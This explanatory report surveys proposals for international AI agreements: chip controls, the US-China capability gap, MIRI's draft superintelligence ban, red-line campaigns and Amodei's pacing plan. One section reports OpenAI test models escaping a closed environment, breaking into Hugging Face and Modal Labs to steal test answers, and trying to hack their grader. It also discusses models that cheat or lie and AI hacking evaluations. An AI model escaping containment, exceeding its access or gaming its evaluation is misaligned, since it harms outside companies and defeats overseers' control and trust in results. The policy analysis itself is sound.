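# International AI treaties and a global AI regulator: proposals that need the major powers to cooperate

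## What an international AI agreement would govern, and who would have to agree

In an international AI agreement, governments would make promises to each other about how their countries develop and use artificial intelligence. Proposals range from short lists of principles to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.) Most of the stricter proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Nearly all of these proposals need the United States and China to accept limits that each fears the other will break.

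### Chips, training and copies

A developer trains a frontier model on AI chips, which are processors that do many simple calculations at once. The developer connects tens of thousands of these chips in a data centre and runs them for weeks or months. The model starts as a huge set of random numbers. It predicts what comes next in text and other data, and the training software adjusts the numbers slightly after each round of errors. A later stage of training rewards useful answers and finished tasks. The final numbers, called the model's "weights", are stored in a file. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Running the model also takes chips, but a company with a large data centre can run a great many copies at once.

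"Compute" means the processing that chips do in either stage. A training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations its chips perform. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on the industry, estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though it labels the figure speculative. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, is rated at about 10^15 operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. By this rough arithmetic, a hundred thousand H100s would need nearly five months to train Grok 4.

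The usual case for regulating chips, set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is based on how hard it is to hide work on that scale. Outsiders can detect a large cluster because it fills a building and draws a lot of power. Suppliers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from people. Inspectors can count chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments can use these properties to see who is developing what and to influence which systems get built, when and by whom. In one small demonstration, Epoch AI's analysts used satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and data on chips to estimate the size of a data centre in Inner Mongolia. They put it at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (*Huawei Horinger*).

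The compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, which weakens the argument. On Epoch's capability index, where the original GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150, Grok 4 scored 147. Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 145 with an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. By the same rough arithmetic, 2,000 H100s could do that run in two months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a similar example, the small model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), thanks to better selection and cleaning of its data. A limit on chips therefore holds back the leading developers more reliably than it holds back those a few months behind.

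### Where the chips and the companies are

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count of large machines, found 75% and 15%. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, drawn from Epoch's database, shows the United States and China together accounting for nearly all training of frontier models by August 2026.

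An agreement that worked by controlling chips would need the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands, though neither has a frontier AI company. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI compute, but Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them.

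China has tried to build its own supply, with limited success so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Huawei lags because it is short of high-bandwidth memory and relies on older manufacturing processes. American export controls, which restrict sales of AI chips and chip-making machines to other countries, worsen both problems. Some Chinese developers get around the controls by using smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, though the plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Other Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026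 is meant to restrict that too, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

American policy has partly shaped the present distribution of chips, so Chinese officials have reason to distrust any agreement that would fix that distribution in place. The totals are also changing, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

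### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are surprisingly close to American ones, given how few chips China has. On Epoch AI's index, American companies built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then perhaps the strongest Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months.

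Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world that month, but by mid-September it had slipped to ninth behind new American releases, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The common reaction to the release, expressed in Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), was therefore premature. The newest figure for the gap comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how long models with freely downloadable weights took to reach the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the gap as about 3% of performance, the lowest on record, but a percentage of a test score is hard to convert into time.

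General benchmarks may also understate how far Chinese models trail American ones. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers report that Kimi K3 never took full control of its target in 41 hacking tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 of them on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These results are preliminary and come from a handful of tests. A fair reading of all the figures is that China's best released models trail by roughly three to eight months overall, and by more in at least one dangerous skill. These comparisons exclude models that companies have built but not released.

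In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current gap between American and Chinese AI may matter less for an agreement than how that gap would change if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they draw from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. If much of China's progress depends on these American sources, a US slowdown would slow China too. Some recent evidence suggests that it does. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed the planned November release of its next flagship model partly because American companies had become better at blocking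 distillation. They also said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. These are anonymous accounts of company plans, and they do not establish how fast China could progress alone.

### Four dangers

People who want an agreement want to prevent different things. Many worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. They worry especially about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build more capable AI systems and the people responsible for safety cannot keep up. An uncontrolled system would threaten the country that built it as well as others, so this is the danger that rival governments most plausibly share an interest in preventing.

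A more familiar worry is misuse by small groups, such as a criminal gang or terrorist cell that might use a model to break into a power grid or make a pathogen. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) quotes the warning: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Chinese officials have voiced related fears. ABC News reported in September that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find and exploit software flaws. Kimi K3, though it trails the leading models, completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network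 had no active defenders, but UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. No government can recall a model's weights once a company has published them.

AI could lead to war between states if it gives one side a decisive military advantage, or if a government attacks first because it expects its rival to gain one. The last danger is a seizure of power. Coups and dictatorships have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and clerks. A company's leaders or a head of government with enough capable AI might not need them.

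A remedy for one of these dangers may do little about another, or make it worse. Limits on training address loss of control, but do little about dangerous models that are already public. Restrictions on publishing weights help against criminals, but don't address an arms race between governments. Putting the most powerful AI under one international authority might ease such a race, but it would also create a single target for anyone who wanted to seize power.

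### How states bind themselves, and how they leave

A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law, while a political commitment is a public promise between governments that has no legal force. The United States treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018 by announcing that he was doing so.

A government that signs a treaty accepts its text and agrees not to defeat its purpose, but is usually not bound by its terms until it ratifies, which can take decades. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear test explosions, in September 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has never ratified it. The treaty is not in force, partly because it requires both countries to ratify.

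American law makes ratification unusually hard. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report, that a treaty binds the United States only after two-thirds of the Senate consents. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. To avoid that vote, presidents often use an executive agreement instead. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own authority, and others are authorised by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Either kind can bind the country in international law, but the next president can more easily drop one that rests on the president's authority alone. Many treaties and executive agreements also need a domestic law before American officials can apply them. An AI agreement probably would, since private companies own most of the chips.

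Weapons treaties normally let their members leave. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile defences required six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001, without a Senate vote, and the withdrawal took effect the following June. Three to six months is roughly the gap between the most advanced American and Chinese AI. That is why drafters of AI treaties worry so much about breakout, in which one party races, secretly or openly, to gain a decisive advantage by leaving or breaking an agreement.

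### Rules, verification and enforcement

Suppose governments agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Someone would first have to decide which stages of training count, whether several smaller runs count as one, and who lowers the limit as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Verification, or checking that each party is keeping the agreement, is a separate task that might involve inspectors, satellites or devices attached to the chips. Enforcement is how the other parties respond when they catch a violation, from public blame to cutting off the violator's supply of chips.

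A global regulator would be an international body with authority to set, inspect or enforce rules on AI across borders. One institution need not do all three, and people who call for a regulator may have only some of these jobs in mind. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it cannot punish those that do. It reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

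The main positions differ on what an agreement should govern, who would have to agree to it, and how much AI development should continue. Supporters of a prohibition want a treaty that forbids superintelligence until someone can show how to build it safely. Others favour pacing, which would slow the growth of capabilities without halting it, under limits that the United States and China can each verify. A third group would create a global regulator modelled on those that oversee nuclear energy, aviation or banking. Some would go further and have states build the most advanced AI together in a single international laboratory. Diplomats at the United Nations and the G20, and the Chinese government with its proposed AI organisation, have focused more on common principles that many countries could accept. Opponents of global rules argue that these would constrain only the countries that obey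 them, giving cheaters an advantage, and would hand too much power to whoever runs the system.

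## A treaty to prohibit superintelligence until it can be built safely

People who want to prohibit superintelligence argue that nobody knows how to make one do what its makers intend. Researchers cannot reliably tell from a model's weights what it will do in situations unlike those in its training. Four members of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They point out that companies have not solved even much easier versions of the problem. Users can still trick models into giving answers that their makers forbid, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users.

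Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the cause. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this may not work with an AI that can outwit the people trying to correct it. Such a system might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or because it was pursuing a goal incompatible with their survival. People in the country that built it would die too, so no country would gain by winning the race. In an online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that any government that understood the danger would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it. They note that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them.

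The claim that no state gains by racing is the weakest step in the argument. It holds if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. But Scher and colleagues say a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a ban, and at those odds the claim is weaker. A leader who saw a 90% chance of lasting dominance, and who expected a rival to take the same gamble, might race anyway.

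Supporters also want governments to act before the danger is obvious. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, warns against waiting for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Scher and colleagues argue for acting soon because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because chips spread to more places every year. They add that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to police how people use it as well as how companies train new ones.

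### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI team's draft treaty has fifteen articles, many modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. The team describes the numbers in the draft as its best guesses. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an earlier, similar draft.

Under Article I, members promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from building it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model against that definition, so the working rules in Article IV depend on how much compute a developer uses.

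| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

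The cap of 10^24 FLOP is one five-hundredth of the training compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and about a quarter of its estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. People could keep using existing models, but no company could train a general-purpose successor on the same scale. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show inspectors all their code and data and use only approved training methods. Sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so an American university might need a Chinese inspector's approval for quite a modest project.

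Article V covers any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is set there partly because a smaller cluster would need two years or more to reach the prohibited level. Owners could keep their chips, but only in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find, list and consolidate every such cluster, and would then update the list at least every 90 days. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic given the timeline in the proposal's own appendix. Authorities are expected to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but to need until the second year for the smallest ones.

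Articles VI and VII cover making and using AI chips. Monitors would follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At data centres, inspectors could use cameras and power readings, and could slow the connections between chips, which hampers training much more than it hampers running a finished model. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

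Articles VIII and IX also restrict research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Officials would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest. American and Chinese investigators could interview researchers, keep track of who employs them and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

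Article III sets up an Executive Council as the governing body. It initially has two members, the United States and China, and acts only when they agree. A technical body handles daily work, and its director can change the limits in an emergency for up to 30 days, after which either member can block the change. Article X requires a government to admit inspectors to a suspect site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the Council has approved the visit by consensus. As drafted, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by having both countries use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

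The remaining articles cover disputes, changes and withdrawal. An accused government has five days to explain itself (Article XI), and members may respond to a serious violation with sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage and military strikes (Article XII). The technical body tests new models to see whether the limits need changing (Article XIII). All members meet every three years to review the agreement, though only the Council can amend it (Article XIV). The agreement has no end date, but a state may leave on 12 months' notice if it first gives up or disables its large clusters and chip-making equipment (Article XV), a much heavier demand than older weapons treaties make. A government that believed its supreme interests were at stake might well refuse to comply, and the proposal acknowledges that penalties did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation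 Treaty.

States outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members could use force against them if they tried to build superintelligence. The authors treat outsiders this harshly because they think a partial ban would not last. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. States that joined would get access to chips but no vote. Taiwan could declare itself bound without formally joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

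Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They suggest building up to it, starting with a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Hotlines and advance notice of large training runs would come next, followed by negotiations on binding limits.

### Other calls for a ban, and for red lines

In the first phase of ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, national governments would pass laws and create institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies would follow, to keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. Scientists would wait until these bodies were in place before working out how to build far more capable AI that people can control. Countries could begin without a treaty, but a government that moved first would have no assurance that its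 rivals would follow.

ControlAI has also drafted a British bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison and have the United States seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The bill's definition includes any system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a far lower threshold than MIRI's, and a court might find that some current models already meet it.

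The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Its brevity helped it attract people who agree on little else. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, once an adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. More than 71,000 people have signed. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own poll found 64% in agreement and 5% in favour of the status quo. People who support the statement may not support chip inspections or limits on research, which it does not mention.

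The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, is narrower. It calls on governments to prohibit particular uses and behaviours of AI but does not specify them. The organisers' examples include giving AI control over nuclear launches, releasing AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and building systems that people cannot shut down. They also include AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without human authorisation. A strict version of that prohibition would block one of the main routes to superintelligence, but as worded, a company could still take that route by authorising it. The looser approach has attracted signatories from the AI industry, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

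The call asked governments to agree on red lines and have them in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers also suggested more modest steps by that date, in which a United Nations resolution could invite negotiations or a group of willing governments could open them. With less than four weeks of the year left, governments have reached no such agreement, and the deadline will almost certainly pass. The organisers' own account of progress up to mid-2026 consists mainly of workshops, meetings with diplomats from more than twenty countries and supportive remarks by politicians. Participants in every workshop named the same six areas of risk, including loss of control. That is encouraging, but diplomats can agree that something is dangerous long before they agree on what to prohibit. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September, the Future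 of Life Institute's Anthony Aguirre welcomed the calls in his *Statement* (2026), but said that the urgency required practical solutions.

### What a ban would cost

A ban would deprive the world of whatever good more capable AI could have done. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and investors and the end of America's technological lead. They reply that people would keep the models they already have, and that researchers could still develop specialised systems for medicine, science and industry. This answers only part of the objection, because much of what people use AI for, from programming to research, depends on general-purpose models, and a ban would hold those close to their present level, possibly for decades.

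Whether a ban is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that MIRI cites, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and most put it lower. MIRI answers that nuclear regulators do not accept dangers hundreds of times less likely. But those regulators license reactors that meet a safety standard, so the comparison supports a ban only if no developer could meet a similar standard for superintelligence. MIRI believes that none could, but many of its opponents doubt this.

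### Policing research

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they propose it because better algorithms can replace compute, so a limit on compute alone would gradually stop working. Members would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, so a university lecturer could break the law by explaining a new training method.

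The proposal's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Whether that rule violates the constitutional right to free speech remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

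Supporters of the restrictions point out that few people do this work; the authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most scientists obey the law and need salaries, so removing funding and the right to publish would probably slow progress a great deal, but it would do less to stop a small group working in secret. Knowledge of AI is already widespread, and a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an entirely new approach. Nuclear secrets, by contrast, began inside a government programme, and a bomb needs rare material. Inspectors would also have to separate harmless research from dangerous research, which is hard, as the draft's lead author acknowledges in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025).

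An authoritarian government could also use these powers, which would give it a list of AI researchers and a legal reason to question them. The authors reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is coming soon, but anyone who thinks it is distant or impossible will see only drawbacks in the new powers.

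### Caps that must keep falling

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years. A developer could then train it on 16 H100s in about a week without telling anyone. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. The limits can therefore last only if the research ban works. Progress also comes in jumps. According to one study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

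Supporters of limits also disagree on where the limits should start. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* gives an example with a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's and high enough to permit Grok 4. The example also limits how fast anyone may run a model, to roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. A forum post, *Beyond the Threshold*, explains that a second limit might help because some models become more capable by doing more computing while they answer, which a cap on training does not restrict.

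MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. This is a greater weakness now, because companies have since released much more capable models. If any of those can do useful AI research, a ban that left them running would let some work toward superintelligence continue.

### When the ban would end

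Supporters describe the ban as temporary, but they have no agreed test for lifting it. The Statement on Superintelligence does not define scientific consensus or specify whose public would have to approve. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including a years-long record of solving AI control problems and agreement that the methods work. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an international group of scientists asked for more exact evidence, such as rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. Nobody yet knows how to produce such evidence. Reviewers critiquing a different proposal in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observed that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

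MIRI expects the worst problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, which would make the test harder to design. If this is right, years of success with weaker systems would not show that the methods work on a superintelligence, and scientists could not check without building one. Some opponents of a long ban think AI could shorten the wait by doing the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because an AI too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, and a stronger one might not be trustworthy.

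They prefer to prepare for a halt lasting decades, since leaders could always end it early. But under their draft, both the United States and China would have to agree to end it. Either country could keep the ban in force after scientists had agreed it was safe to lift, for instance because it expected the other to reach superintelligence first.

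## A mutual slowdown that each side can check

Under pacing, companies would keep training better models, but more slowly. Governments would have to agree on how fast is too fast, rather than on when to lift a ban, and each would need some assurance that the other had slowed down too. Many supporters of pacing believe companies could learn to build superintelligence safely if they had more time.

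### The July letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, and Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies.

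The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their main fear was recursive self-improvement. They also argued that no company or country could slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

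A request like this is easy to sign because it requires nothing of the companies and does not specify what the tools are or when anyone would use them. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws soon asked for more. In a letter dated 4 September, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

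A week before the employees' letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on hacking tasks in a closed environment. According to Nolan, the models found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the open internet. They then used stolen login details and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems and steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face's staff contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own experiment.

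Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the models hacked Modal Labs, another technology company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the models attacked these companies without being told to, in order to raise a test score.

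### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this incident as one of two reasons for a slowdown. He described the agents (models acting on their own over many steps) as a "fanatically devoted collective". Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they also tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a personal forecast, but the less severe incidents he reports at other companies, including Anthropic, make it harder to treat OpenAI's failure as isolated.

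His other reason is recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in June that its Claude models were writing most of the code added to its codebase. But writing code is only part of AI research, and Amodei accepts that AI cannot yet build its successor without people.

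Amodei thinks the pause that some people called for in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can do these things, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them would greatly reduce the risk. If MIRI is right that the worst problems will appear only in far more capable systems, extra time with current models would help much less than Amodei hopes.

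### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to admit "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Without them, outsiders would have only the company's word that it had slowed down. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Anthropic's evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found.

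In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. American antitrust law is an obstacle. A writer in Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms but condemn some kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output. A joint promise to hold back new models could look like an agreement of that kind. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that fear of antitrust action might deter even useful cooperation on safety. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

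In the third, global step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes this as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China would be negotiating with a country that was still trying to restrict its supply of chips. It has further reason to be wary because an earlier Amodei essay framed cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* observes.

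### How Altman and Musk responded

Altman publicly agreed on 12 September that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no promise in that post.

Two days later Altman went further, saying that pacing does not mean stopping and that companies need not wait for Congress or an antitrust exemption to begin, according to Constantin's second report, *Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a documented argument that the work is safe, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. A company can write a safety case alone, but it would still need legal cover to agree on a speed limit with its competitors.

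On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, a research group that tests AI models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI linked the agreements to a different set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (here meaning AI in general). It called the arrangement a first phase, so access may still widen.

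### What the November essay changed

In the sequel, published on 30 November, Amodei turned from voluntary steps by companies to a law he wanted Congress to pass. It would have five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new law.

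The speed limit is the most concrete part. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve future ones. Amodei suggested starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could make much longer. The wait would give outsiders time to examine each new model before it helped build the next.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a move from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work, and was not responding to a security breach. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial"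 because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both measures are voluntary, so Anthropic could drop either one.

### Slowing the United States first

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has worked out in more detail what a government might require. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an international effort to pace the frontier as part of a wider set of policies. Under that plan, countries coordinate before the United States regulates its own companies heavily. Its follow-up, *How to pace the US frontier*, written the week after the July letter, considers the opposite order, in which Washington starts at home and then tries to extend the limits abroad. Like tilmanr and Schaeffer, the group expects a US slowdown to slow China as well, by leaving Chinese companies less to distil or steal.

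The simplest of the project's four options is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. Auditors could check this fairly easily, but companies might stockpile training data during the pause, and engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

A longer-lasting rule would divide up each company's compute. At least 70% might go to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Safety research and capabilities research overlap so much that a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. The project would therefore make companies publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then pay for the work and give its rivals the benefits. But a company might keep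 its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so the project would start with a 5% share and allow some exceptions.

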